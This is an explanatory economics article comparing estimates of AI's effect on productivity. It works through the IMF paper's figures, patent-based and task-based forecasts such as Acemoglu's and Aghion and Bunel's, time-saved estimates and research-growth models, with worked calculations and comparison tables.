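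Combining many countries in one regression provides more data, but it usually requires assuming that β, the effect of an AI patent, is the same in each. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* gives reason to doubt this, because it finds that patents in core AI and in AI-enhanced robots follow a common long-run path fairly closely in China but are less closely connected in the United States. The number of AI patents may therefore partly reflect factory automation in China but something else in the United States. Country fixed effects don't solve this problem, because they allow for differences in productivity levels but not in β. Economists can estimate β separately for each country, but each estimate then rests on far less data.

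### Why earlier patent studies disagree

The most relevant earlier study of whole economies, *Artificial intelligence and productivity* (Parteka and Kordalska, 2023), found that AI played a negligible role in recorded productivity growth. Parteka and Kordalska added AI patents and scientific publications to a model of productivity growth, which they estimated for OECD countries and then for a larger group that included non-OECD countries. The result held across different sets of countries, controls and measures of AI.

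They interpret this as a "modern productivity paradox", in which technology advances dramatically while productivity hardly grows. The original paradox was about computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

This result is compatible with the IMF estimate, despite the apparent conflict, because a country study would struggle to detect an effect of 1%. Spread over 17 years, a 1% gain is about 0.06 percentage points a year. If half of 36 countries got that gain, the other half got nothing, and growth in each country varied by about two points from year to year, the estimated difference in average growth between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.16 points, nearly three times the effect. The study would usually fail to detect the real gain. These numbers are illustrative, but no realistic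 set of countries would eliminate the problem.

Country data can also understate how useful AI is, because patents don't record where AI is used. A country that imports most of its AI can appear to have very little, and its productivity gains then count as growth without AI.

Studies of companies find much larger effects. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues reviewed studies of AI other than generative AI and found productivity gains of up to 10%, similar to those from earlier digital technologies. Some of these studies measure whether a firm uses AI, one measures whether it has at least one AI patent, and others count its AI patents. A yes-or-no patent measure doesn't distinguish a company with one patent from a company with a thousand, so its coefficient is the average productivity gap between firms with and without AI patents. The coefficient on a patent count shows how productivity varies with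 the number of patents.

Large productivity gains at individual companies can add little to the economy as a whole. In the study of 5,257 companies, the benefit was concentrated in small and medium-sized firms and in services. If the firms that gain produce 2% of a country's output, for example, and become 5% more productive, they directly add only 0.1% to that output. Every company in the sample had applied for an AI patent, so the results don't show how much other firms gained from using AI.

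These company studies allow a rough check on the IMF range. If AI made its users 10% more productive, they would have to produce 8 to 12% of all output for productivity across the economy to rise by 0.8 to 1.2%. According to official figures cited by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, fewer than 5% of US firms reported using AI in early 2024. Large firms tend to adopt new technology first, so AI users' share of output was probably well above their share of firms. But 10% is the top of the range of estimated gains, and the IMF paper's period ends in 2017, seven years before those adoption figures.

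A gain of about 1% by 2017 looks possible from direct use of AI alone, but it is not a conservative estimate. It is more plausible if AI also helped firms that didn't use it themselves, for example through cheaper or better supplies, and less plausible if part of the 10% reflects well-run companies that would have done better without AI.

The studies disagree largely because they differ in what they can detect. Country data are too noisy to reveal a 1% effect, and company data can exaggerate the gain because more successful firms are more likely to develop AI. Industry data fall in between. If a tenth of the economy received the entire 1% gain, output per worker there would rise by 10%, enough to stand out against other industries. But when the gain is that concentrated, other changes in those few industries, such as the growth of the internet, could also most easily be mistaken for an effect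 of AI.

### Wages and labor's share of income

Workers don't necessarily receive the full gain when output per worker rises. Using data going back to 2000, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini find in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* that labor's share of income fell as regional AI innovation grew. Johnston and Makridis (2026) also find signs of a falling labor share in more recent US data in *AI, Output, and Employment*, even though employment rose in the jobs where AI is likely to need human collaboration.

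These findings are compatible with the higher wages in the British study. Suppose an economy produces $100 per worker, of which $60 goes to labor. If AI raises output to $101 and pay to $60.30, workers earn 0.5% more, but their share falls from 60% to 59.7%. The owners of capital receive the other 70 cents of the added dollar. The IMF paper's historical estimate is for the gain in output, and pay could have risen by more or less.

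## How the long-run figure of up to 3.8% is reached

Economists have two main ways to estimate a long-run effect from a historical one. They can extrapolate, multiplying the past effect of AI by the amount of AI they expect in the future. Or they can build a model of the economy and calculate where it settles once AI has spread, often using the historical effect to decide how powerful AI should be in the model. The IMF working paper's headline results, 0.8 to 1.2% for 2000–2017 and up to 3.8% for the long run, could come from either method, but comparing them shows how much more AI would have to contribute in the future than it did in the past.

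### Scaling up the historical effect

The simplest extrapolation assumes that the gain is proportional to the rise in AI exposure, which is how far an economy's work overlaps with what AI can do or what AI patents describe:

long-run gain = historical gain × (future rise in exposure ÷ rise in exposure from 2000 to 2017)

The upper limit of 3.8% is 3.2 to 4.75 times the historical gain of 0.8% to 1.2%. If the effect were proportional to AI exposure, exposure would have to rise by about three to five times as much as it did between 2000 and 2017. This calculation uses only the two headline figures, and the paper may not treat the effect as proportional. If the 3.8% counts from 2000, it already includes the historical gain, which leaves 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for the years after 2017. Exposure would then have to rise by about two to four times its earlier increase.

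Proportionality is a strong assumption because it means the millionth AI patent raises output per worker as much as the thousandth. Regressions on patents often use logarithms instead, so that each doubling of AI patents adds the same percentage. The table compares the two versions using the AI Index's worldwide count, which rose almost fivefold from 2000 to 2019. The comparison assumes that this rise produced the gain of 0.8 to 1.2%, although the count ends two years after the IMF paper's period.

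| Yearly AI patents, compared with 2019 | Further gain if each patent adds the same amount | Further gain if each doubling adds the same percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0–1.5% | 0.4–0.5% |
| 5 times | 4.1–6.1% | 0.8–1.3% |
| 10 times | 9.2–13.7% | 1.2–1.8% |
| 100 times | 101–151% | 2.4–3.6% |

A 3.8% gain requires 3.5 to 4.7 times as many AI patents a year as in 2019 if each patent adds the same amount to productivity, or about 120 to 1,400 times as many if each doubling of patents adds the same percentage. The first assumption can't hold for very large increases, since it's hard to believe that more patenting alone would double output per worker, but it may be a fair approximation for smaller ones.

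In an extrapolation, the choice between a logarithmic and a proportional relationship can matter far more than the uncertainty about the historical effect. Raising the historical effect from 0.8% to 1.2% increases the long-run gain by half. With ten times as many patents, assuming a proportional relationship instead of a logarithmic one increases the gain more than sevenfold.

Growth on that scale is realistic. The Chicago Fed's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) reports that US filings for AI patents have increased at least tenfold since 2015. The comparison with the table is rough, because some of that growth came before 2018 and the table covers patents published worldwide rather than US filings. A tenfold rise would be more than enough for a 3.8% gain if productivity rises in proportion to patents, but would give only a third to a half of that gain if productivity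 rises with the logarithm of patents.

Data from 2000 to 2017 offer little help in choosing between the two. Economists would need to see whether AI's effect grew in step with patenting, but other changes in productivity were much larger. According to Conference Board figures cited in *Artificial intelligence and productivity*, growth in output per hour in mature economies fell from 2.1% a year in 2000–2007 to 1.1% in 2011–2019, just as AI patenting accelerated. A slowdown of that size reduces output in a single year by about as much as AI raised it over 17 years, by the IMF paper's estimate. Comparing industries can remove a slowdown they all share, but splitting the period in two leaves even less data for detecting an already small effect.

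### Modeling the long run

A general equilibrium model calculates prices, wages and output in all markets together, so a change in one industry affects the others. To estimate a long-run gain, economists solve the model once without further progress in AI and once with it, letting workers and capital adjust fully each time. The gain is the difference in output per worker between the two solutions.

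Historical estimates usually enter such a model through calibration, which means choosing the model's unknown values so that it reproduces something economists have measured. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, does this for employment and wages. Both fell more in US commuting zones where more firms adopted AI, but this only shows how those areas did relative to others. Huang therefore calibrated a model of many regions to the local differences to estimate the national effect. If one more firm in every thousand adopts AI, the share of the population in work changes by anything from −0.20 to +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much AI reduces costs. The same local evidence is compatible with both job losses and gains. A model calibrated to a historical productivity effect of about 1% could likewise give very different long-run results under different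 assumptions about costs.

The model also needs an assumption about how far AI will spread. New technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, such as

adoption in year t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (t − m)))

where s sets the speed and m is the year in which adoption reaches half its ceiling. As the years pass, the exponential term shrinks toward zero and adoption approaches the ceiling, whatever the speed. If AI eventually spread to 40% of the economy instead of 80%, a gain of 3.8% that was proportional to adoption would fall to 1.9%. If it reached 80% but took twice as long, the long-run gain would still be 3.8%. Slow adoption today is therefore a good reason to doubt that the full gain will come by 2035, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will ever come.

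Structural models can also produce large estimates. Lennox and Dixon (2026) model the long-run effect of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, on 45 industries and 97 occupations in Australia. In their model, people can do each task alone or with AI, or equipment and AI services can do it automatically. Real GDP ends up 29.8% higher, nearly eight times the IMF paper's upper limit, though a gain in total output is not strictly comparable with a gain in output per worker. About a third of the GDP gain, roughly 10 percentage points, comes directly from higher productivity in individual tasks. That is still well above 3.8%, so the wider adjustment of the economy can't explain the whole difference. Lennox and Dixon's model starts from how much of each job generative AI could affect, and generative AI could affect a much broader range of work than most inventions before 2017.

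The phrase "up to" doesn't show how low the IMF paper's other results go. Such results can be sensitive to regulation. Misch and colleagues find that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together reduce Europe's gains by over 30% if they halved AI exposure in the affected tasks, occupations and sectors. If the gain is proportional to exposure, more than 60% of it must come from those areas. A cut of over 30% would lower the 3.8% figure to less than 2.7%.

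The most important assumptions in either method are probably how much work AI eventually affects and how much productivity rises as that amount grows. Both are hard to estimate from a period when few businesses used AI.

### Differences between countries and industries

Cerutti and colleagues estimate that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Their model of the world economy is based on how exposed each country's work is to AI, how well prepared the country is to use it, and what access it has to the technology. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

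The global average would be lower than the gain in advanced economies if other countries gain less. For example, if advanced economies produce 60% of world output and gain 3.8%, while other countries gain half as much, the global gain is 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.4 × 1.9, or about 3.0%. If 3.8% is instead the global average, advanced economies must gain more.

Some of the gap could close with time. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find that well-prepared advanced economies tend to adopt AI earlier and grow faster immediately, while emerging economies fall behind temporarily, though possibly for a long time. Emerging economies would then gain later, but not necessarily less, in the long run. Imam and Temple are less optimistic about countries whose workers have too little education and training to absorb new technology. Access to AI might do little for those countries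 unless it also became cheaper for them to learn and implement.

Trade could spread the benefits of AI further. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD working paper, models the gains in real income per person over the next decade in OECD and G20 countries, including the links between their economies. If AI makes foreign software cheaper, a country that imports it gains real income even if its own workers produce no more. This gain would not necessarily raise labor productivity, so the 3.8% figure may not include it.

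Differences between industries also complicate extrapolation. For the United States, Filippucci and colleagues project the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in industries that rely on manual work. The historical effect may be a poor guide to gains in those services, because much of the AI patented before 2018, such as machine vision, is more useful in factories.

### Why the past may understate the gain

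Generative AI can help with far more kinds of work than most AI from 2000 to 2017. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, can help with still more. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) use data on how people use AI to estimate that it already saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. They call this figure indicative. The time saved doesn't amount to a 3.4% rise in output, because people can spend it on checking the AI's work, on less valuable tasks or on nothing in particular. But even if only a third of it became extra output, current AI would be contributing about as much as the IMF paper finds for all 17 years of its historical period.

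More recent evidence also suggests that the effect of AI has changed. Johnston and Makridis compare US industries and states whose occupations are more or less exposed to AI. Output rose by 7% for each standard deviation of exposure (a typical difference between industries or places), and the effect appeared only in 2021, when AI tools for businesses came onto the market. The 7% is a difference between more and less exposed workplaces, so it doesn't give a national total. The timing is more useful here because it suggests that an estimate ending in 2017 would miss the start of a much stronger effect.

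Inventions from before 2018 may also have had most of their effect later. If inventions take eight years on average to reach most of their users, a patent from 2015 would have its effect around 2023, so part of the long-run gain would come from technology that already existed in 2017.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) discusses the productivity J-curve, a pattern in which measured productivity first stalls while firms reorganize around a new technology, then rises. For example, a company might pay its staff to spend a year redesigning its warehouse around AI, but the redesign doesn't count as output. If many firms were at this stage in 2017, the historical estimate would be too low. The review also describes research by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that national accounts can miss better quality and saved time. This is a weaker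 argument for a larger figure, because those benefits won't appear in future labor productivity figures either if the accounts continue to miss them.

AI is also getting much cheaper. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Cheaper AI makes more tasks worth automating, but the benefit depends on AI's share of the total cost. Suppose a firm would pay $10,000 a year for an AI model and $90,000 for staff to set it up and check its results. A 13-fold cut in the model's price reduces the total by about 9%. Another 13-fold cut a year later reduces it by less than 1%. Falling prices will make a larger difference if AI agents can also take over much of the setup and checking.

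### Why the past may overstate the gain

Businesses usually start with the most profitable uses of a technology, so later uses may add less. An automated inspector helps a factory that loses thousands of bottles to undetected cracks much more than one that rarely breaks a bottle. Additional patents may also add less, since a tenfold increase in filings could include many more minor inventions.

Tasks that AI does not affect also limit the gain. If a nurse spends a fifth of each shift on paperwork and AI takes over all of it, the nurse can care for at most 25% more patients in the same time, however good the AI becomes at paperwork. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI* lists work that requires physical presence among the obstacles to economy-wide gains, along with energy supply and bottlenecks within organizations. Better robots could remove part of this limit, so it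 is a stronger objection to large gains in the next ten years than in the next fifty.

Large gains in experiments don't guarantee large gains in the economy. *AI Paradox* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, reports productivity gains of 15 to 60% in studies of individual workers and firms, but notes that these have yet to appear in aggregate statistics. It attributes the gap to slow diffusion, the cost of reorganizing and the limits of measurement. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas adds that many of these studies cover narrow, well-defined tasks, and that researchers prompt participants to use AI and often train them, which is more help than most employees get. According to the Bank for International Settlements, firms' gains also depend on having the right skills and ways of organizing work. Where these are permanently missing, maximum adoption and the long-run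 gain are both lower.

Even with these objections, a threefold to fivefold increase over the 2000–2017 effect does not look especially ambitious, because few firms used AI then and it can do much more now. A bigger worry is that the historical estimate may include gains from computers and the internet. If they accounted for two thirds of the measured effect, the same proportional extrapolation would give only about 1.3% instead of 3.8%. Today's AI might still be capable enough to justify a figure of 3.8% or more, but the evidence would have to come from newer data.

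## Forecasts built from tasks and time saved

Most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity start from the tasks people do at work rather than from patents. They estimate how many of these tasks AI could make cheaper and add up the savings. Economists can use evidence on generative AI for this, which data ending in 2017 can't include. The forecasts range from far below the IMF paper's 3.8% to far above it.

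The approach became standard after *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applied it to the United States. The first version, released in 2024 by MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, forecast that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That year, *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used different numbers in the same formula and forecast a gain about ten times as large.

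### From Hulten's theorem to a formula

The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, the 1978 result economists use to weight each industry when adding up productivity gains. The theorem also applies to tasks. If a task becomes cheaper, economy-wide TFP rises by the percentage fall in the task's cost multiplied by the task's share of all costs.

Suppose a town spends $100 million a year on labor and capital, $2 million of it on bookkeeping, and AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 25%. The town now gets the same books for $1.5 million, which frees workers and equipment worth $500,000. If they produce $500,000 worth of something else, the town's output rises by 0.5% (2% times 25%) with no additional labor or capital.

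This reasoning holds only if prices reflect what resources could produce elsewhere. A bookkeeper who earns $50,000 must be able to add about $50,000 of output in another job. That is roughly true in competitive markets and less true in others. The change also has to be small, because a large one would alter how much the town spends on bookkeeping.

Adding up the savings on every task that AI affects gives

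TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

where the share depends on how much the tasks cost, not on how many there are. As Acemoglu points out, this works whether AI takes over a task completely or helps a person do it, as long as the benefit comes from cheaper or more productive work on existing tasks.

Each half of the formula has two inputs, which the MIT Stone Center sets side by side for the two papers. Acemoglu assumes that tasks exposed to AI account for 20% of GDP and that businesses would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, so AI affects 4.6% of the economy. On these tasks it saves 27% of labor costs. But a task also requires equipment and office space, and labor makes up only 53.5% of the total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The result is

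4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

or about 0.07% a year for ten years.

Aghion and Bunel assume that 60% of the economy is exposed and that half of that is profitable to automate, so AI affects 30%. A 40% saving on labor, with a labor share of 57%, cuts the total cost of these tasks by 22.8%. Their result is

30% × 22.8% = 6.8%

or about 0.68 percentage points a year.

Hulten's theorem is only an approximation for changes that large. If the economy kept using all tasks in the same proportions, Aghion and Bunel's inputs would give a gain of about 7.3% instead of 6.8%. If people used so much more of the tasks AI made cheaper that spending on them stayed the same, the gain would be about 8.1%. With Acemoglu's inputs, the same two assumptions give 0.67% and 0.72%, so the approximation explains almost none of the disagreement between the papers.

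### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The last column of this table starts from Acemoglu's forecast and replaces one input at a time with Aghion and Bunel's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year TFP gain with this input replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
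| Average saving on labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of costs, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |

Differences in several inputs produce the gap. Exposure contributes the most, with a ratio of three to one, and the other differences together widen the gap by a further factor of almost three and a half. The BIS also cites higher exposure as one reason several later forecasts, at 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, are far above Acemoglu's. It describes them as about an order of magnitude larger, but they range from about four to thirteen times his figure.

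Some of Acemoglu's inputs now look low. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a business may have to pay for a system designed around its own products. A bakery faces a large fixed cost if it wants a camera to check its loaves, but it can buy a subscription for help with its emails. Falling prices since the study should also have raised the 23%. The 27% comes from experiments with early language models, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own.

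A different problem with Aghion and Bunel's inputs is that they may be inconsistent with each other. A broader definition of exposure includes tasks that AI helps with only a little, which should lower the average saving. If AI saves 40% of labor costs on the most suitable 20% of the economy but only 10% on the next 40%, the average saving across all 60% is 20%, which alone would halve their forecast to 3.4%.

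Acemoglu also argues that even 0.66% could be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. Other tasks depend heavily on context and have no obvious right answer for a system to learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers the ten-year forecast to less than 0.53%. This adjustment is sensible, but it reduces the forecast by only about a fifth, so it matters much less than the choice of exposure estimate.

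The IMF paper's upper limit falls between the two forecasts. In TFP terms it is about 2.3%, roughly three and a half times Acemoglu's figure and a third of Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu's exposure combined with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs gives almost exactly the same number:

20% × 50% × 40% × 57% = 2.3%

A 3.8% gain is possible even if AI affects only a fifth of the economy, provided businesses automate half of the tasks there and save 40% on the labor for those tasks. The task-based forecasts are for gains within ten years, while the IMF paper's figure is for the long run.

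The formula contains no dates. Acemoglu divides the total gain by ten to get yearly figures, as do Aghion and Bunel, and a shorter period would make those figures much higher. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios run for six years, to 2030, and the MIT Stone Center expresses them in similar terms. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks and businesses use it in 20% of the cases where they could, which raises TFP by 0.7%. That is close to Acemoglu's total but comes four years sooner. The substantial scenario, with 30% of tasks and 40% adoption, gives 3.1%. In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13.4% because AI affects half of all tasks, businesses use it in 60% of cases, and each use more than doubles productivity.

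Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast without the task formula, by assuming that AI will resemble earlier technological revolutions. They estimated that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade, or about 8 to 14% in total. This method avoids guessing how many tasks AI will affect, but it assumes much of what the forecast is supposed to establish, that AI is comparable to those earlier technologies.

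### Industries and adoption

Multiplying national averages hides differences between industries, so the OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* combines the gains that experiments have found for individual workers with estimates of how exposed each activity is to AI and how quickly firms will adopt it. A general equilibrium model then adds up the effects, including those that pass from one industry to another. For example, if AI makes accounting cheaper, a furniture maker that buys accounting services can produce at lower cost even if it never uses AI.

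*Miracle or Myth?* puts the gain in US labor productivity at 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year, or about 4 to 9% over the ten years of the forecast. The low end is slightly above the IMF paper's long-run upper limit of 3.8%. Both figures are for labor productivity, so they can be compared directly.

In their 2026 paper on US industries, Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, up from a maximum of 0.6 in the earlier paper. The size of the Baumol effect, the drag from slow-growing sectors, depends on how readily customers switch to things that become cheaper (the elasticity of substitution) and on how easily workers and capital can move between industries.

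Suppose industries that account for 30% of spending become 20% more productive while the others stay the same. With an elasticity of one, customers buy enough of the cheaper products to keep their spending shares constant, and total output rises by 5.6%. With an elasticity of zero, they want everything in fixed proportions. Output still rises by 5.3% if workers and capital can move to the other industries and be equally productive there. If they can't move, those industries can't expand, so customers don't want more from the more productive ones and total output doesn't rise.

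Filippucci and colleagues also find that the drag stays small if the elasticity is large enough or resources move freely. It could still be serious in an economy where neither is true. Workers who lose jobs in finance can't quickly become nurses, and a bank's software is no use in a hospital ward. The Baumol effect is therefore a better reason to expect productivity gains to start slowly than to expect them to end up small, except where people have to move permanently into less productive work.

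*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on how earlier technologies spread. It projects that AI will raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. The projected boost to yearly growth is largest in the early 2030s and then fades.

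The last figure is almost identical to the IMF paper's upper limit, perhaps by coincidence, and the projection illustrates one way a gain of this size could arrive over "the long run". Less than half of it would come in the first ten years, and some people who start work today would retire before the full gain arrived. The Penn Wharton Budget Model warns that its projections use limited data on AI's early effects and could change significantly. The slow timeline is probably the projections' weakest part, since businesses can start using generative AI on computers they already own, whereas factories had to install new motors and wiring to benefit from electricity.

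### Europe and the rest of the world

For Europe, Misch and colleagues vary the inputs of Acemoglu's formula and estimate a TFP gain of about 1% over five years, or 0.2% a year. This is around three times Acemoglu's yearly figure for the United States, so their forecast is modest only compared with more optimistic ones. The gains are larger in richer countries. If regulation halved AI exposure in the work it covers, Europe's gain would shrink by a combined total of over 30%, to less than 0.7%. Without that loss, TFP growing at 0.2% a year would take a little over eleven years to rise by the 2.3% that corresponds to the IMF paper's 3.8%.

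Cerutti and colleagues expect AI to favor rich countries, whose workers do more of the office work that AI can help with and whose firms have better data, skills and computing. Their model also gives an unusual result for exchange rates, in which AI can make a country less expensive compared with others. Productivity gains in export industries usually do the opposite. They raise wages throughout the economy, including in businesses such as hairdressing that have not become more productive, so local services cost more. Economists call this the Balassa–Samuelson effect. AI can reverse it because it has a large impact on services that people buy and sell within a country, and can make those cheaper. Comparing national incomes at market exchange rates could therefore understate the gain in a country where AI had lowered local prices.

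In the central scenario of *AI meets trade*, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person, depending on the country. Over a decade, that would raise income per person by about 1% to 10%, so a world average is a poor guide to what any one country should expect. Countries that are slow to adopt AI can benefit from cheaper imports and learn from those ahead of them, but they need to use AI widely themselves to keep their most exposed industries competitive.

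Georgieva's October 2026 figure, about half a percentage point a year added to global growth for a decade, is in the middle of that range. It is also within the OECD's range for US labor productivity, which makes it fairly optimistic, since poorer countries should bring the global average down. Population growth can't explain why her figure is that high, because it covers only the growth that AI adds.

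### What time saved is worth

Fan and Nguyen measure what AI does now instead of forecasting what it will do. They use five rounds of data, from January 2025 to February 2026, from the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Anthropic's Claude AI models. They estimate how much working time AI saves and value it at what the labor would have cost, which comes to $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP.

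If labor receives 60% of GDP, time savings worth 3.4% of GDP equal 5.7% of all labor costs. At average pay, this would mean that AI saves every worker about two and a quarter hours in a 40-hour week. The actual number is probably smaller, because AI use is more common in well-paid jobs, where an hour of work is paid more. In developing economies, Fan and Nguyen find that virtually all the value comes from a small group of professionals. In high-income countries, the value is spread across more workers, and in many of them it is becoming more widespread. Not having English as an official language slows this spread.

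The two totals also imply a combined GDP of about $79 trillion, well below world GDP. The estimate therefore probably leaves out some large economies, and the 3.4% shouldn't be read as a global average.

Like Hulten's theorem, the calculation multiplies the amount of affected work by the saving on it. If all the theorem's conditions held and AI cost nothing, the 3.4% would be a gain in TFP. AI would then already have delivered five times the gain Acemoglu expected in ten years, and half the gain Aghion and Bunel expected. Acemoglu's forecast may have been too low, which would explain part of the gap. But saved time may also not all become extra output, for several reasons.

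Estimates of time saved may include hours that nobody would have spent. Suppose a consultant asks AI for a 20-page summary of the Danish furniture market, which would take a person two days to write. Without AI, the consultant would have spent an hour reading a few articles. AI therefore saves at most an hour, but a method based on how long a person would need to write the summary counts two days. This problem grows as AI gets cheaper, because people start to use it for work they would never have paid anyone to do.

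Even if the time saving is real, the employer still has to put that time to use. A lawyer who drafts a contract in one hour instead of three can take on more clients only if more people want to hire the lawyer. If the lawyer goes home early, output per hour rises but output per worker doesn't. If the lawyer stays at the office without doing any more work, neither changes.

It also matters whose time AI saves. Imas cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. A manager's hour costs more, so saving it adds more to the estimate, but the effect on output is harder to predict than when an hour is saved on a production line. Imas also notes that employees may not be using AI for productive tasks.

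A rough calculation shows how quickly these losses add up. Suppose that a quarter of the measured saving is for work nobody would have done otherwise, that people use half of the remaining time for new work, and that this work is worth 80% of their usual pay. Then

3.4% × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0%

These shares are invented, and the result leaves out what businesses pay for AI and the time they spend learning to use it. The 3.4% figure could also be too low, because it doesn't include improvements in quality, such as a contract with fewer mistakes, and AI use has continued to grow since February 2026.

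### The forecasts side by side

The table gives each figure as its source reports it. Yearly figures in percentage points are amounts added to the growth rate.

| Source | Measure | Region | Horizon | Result | Yearly or cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF working paper (September 2026) | Labor productivity | Headline figure names no region | Long run | Up to 3.8% | Cumulative |
| Acemoglu | TFP | United States | 10 years | Up to 0.66% | Cumulative |
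| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | TFP | No specific country | 10 years | 0.68 points (median) | Yearly |
| Aghion and Bunel, past revolutions | Aggregate productivity | No specific country | 10 years | 0.8–1.3 points | Yearly |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | TFP | United States | 10 years | 0.25–0.6 points | Yearly |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | Labor productivity | United States | 10 years | 0.4–0.9 points | Yearly |
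| Filippucci and colleagues (2026) | TFP | United States | 10 years | Up to 0.9 points | Yearly |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Productivity and GDP | United States | To 2075 | 3.7% | Cumulative |
| Misch and colleagues | TFP | 31 European countries | 5 years | About 1% | Cumulative |
| Cerutti and colleagues | Effect on growth | World | Model simulation | Over twice as large in advanced as in low-income countries | Neither (a ratio) |
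| *AI meets trade* | Real income per person | OECD and G20 countries | 10 years | 0.1–0.95 points | Yearly |
| Georgieva | Total output | World | 10 years | About 0.5 points | Yearly |
| Fan and Nguyen | Labor cost of time saved | Countries in their usage data | Now | 3.4% of GDP | Value per year, not a growth rate |

The forecast in the table most comparable to the 3.8% is the OECD's, which also measures labor productivity. Added up over a decade, even the low end of the OECD's yearly range exceeds the IMF paper's upper limit. Among the TFP forecasts, only Acemoglu's is clearly lower than 3.8%. The forecast by Misch and colleagues covers five years and could end up higher or lower, depending on what happens afterward. The 3.8% is therefore a fairly cautious estimate for this literature, particularly for a maximum with no deadline.

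Agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Most of them use some version of Acemoglu's method, and they draw on the same small group of experiments and exposure measures. If those experiments exaggerate what AI does in ordinary workplaces, nearly all the forecasts are too high. The IMF paper uses patent data, so its errors are likely to be different.

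The task formula also leaves out products that don't exist yet and AI that helps researchers invent them. Economists who include these effects can get larger numbers. The model behind MS2Discovery's *AI as an innovation*, for example, gives a gain in labor productivity of up to one percentage point a year in the US and about 0.3 in Europe.

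## Forecasts in which AI speeds up research

Task-based forecasts mostly cover level effects, which are savings that recur every year but don't grow. For example, if AI cuts a company's bookkeeping costs by a quarter, the company keeps saving that amount each year. But if AI helps a seed company develop better corn twice as fast, each year's harvest can improve on the last by more than it used to. Forecasts that include faster invention range from gains of a few tenths of a percentage point a year to output that becomes infinite within a decade.

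### How new ideas depend on old ones

Economists often describe research with an equation such as

new ideas per year = θ × R × A^φ

- A is the stock of existing ideas, which raises TFP as it grows.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- θ is research productivity, the number of ideas that a given effort produces.
- φ captures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help researchers, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if the easiest ideas are already gone.

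Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, θ × R × A^(φ−1). Suppose AI doubles θ once and research effort otherwise grows as before. If φ is 1, ideas grow twice as fast forever, which is a growth effect. If φ is below 1, growth doubles at first and then falls back to its old rate, because each further percentage gain gets harder as the stock of ideas grows. The stock ends up 2^(1/(1−φ)) times as large as it would have been without AI, or about 1.4 times as large if φ is −1. When φ is below 1, AI can raise growth permanently only by making research more productive year after year.

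The IMF working paper's estimate of "up to 3.8%" cannot include a permanent rise in the growth rate, because the gain would eventually exceed any fixed limit. It could include a one-time rise in research productivity. The estimate is equivalent to a TFP gain of about 2.3%, and if φ is −1, a rise of less than 5% in research productivity would eventually produce all of it. If TFP normally grows 1% a year, though, half of that gain would take about 35 years.

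The historical estimate includes gains from faster research only if the resulting products raised output by 2017. If AI helped a chemist find a new material in 2014 but factories started using it in 2020, the estimate excludes the gain. A long-run figure based on that estimate would therefore include little of AI's effect on research.

### An economy with an innovation sector

The forecast of up to one percentage point a year for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe comes from Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. They divide the economy into an upstream sector, which produces commercial knowledge such as software, designs and marketing plans, and a downstream sector, which uses that knowledge to produce everything else. For example, the upstream sector produces facial recognition software, and an airport that uses it to check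 passengers is downstream. A carmaker's software team also counts as upstream, though the rest of the company does not.

In this model, AI raises labor productivity in two ways. The production effect comes from making knowledge more efficiently. It equals total factor productivity growth in the upstream sector multiplied by that sector's share of the economy. The use effect comes from giving workers more software, a form of capital deepening. It equals the growth in software capital per unit of labor multiplied by software's share of income.

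Bontadini and colleagues measure both effects by combining official US productivity data with surveys of companies' spending on research and development (R&D). They count software R&D as part of software because it includes much of the cost of training AI models. They estimate that software R&D made up 45% of US business R&D in 2022.

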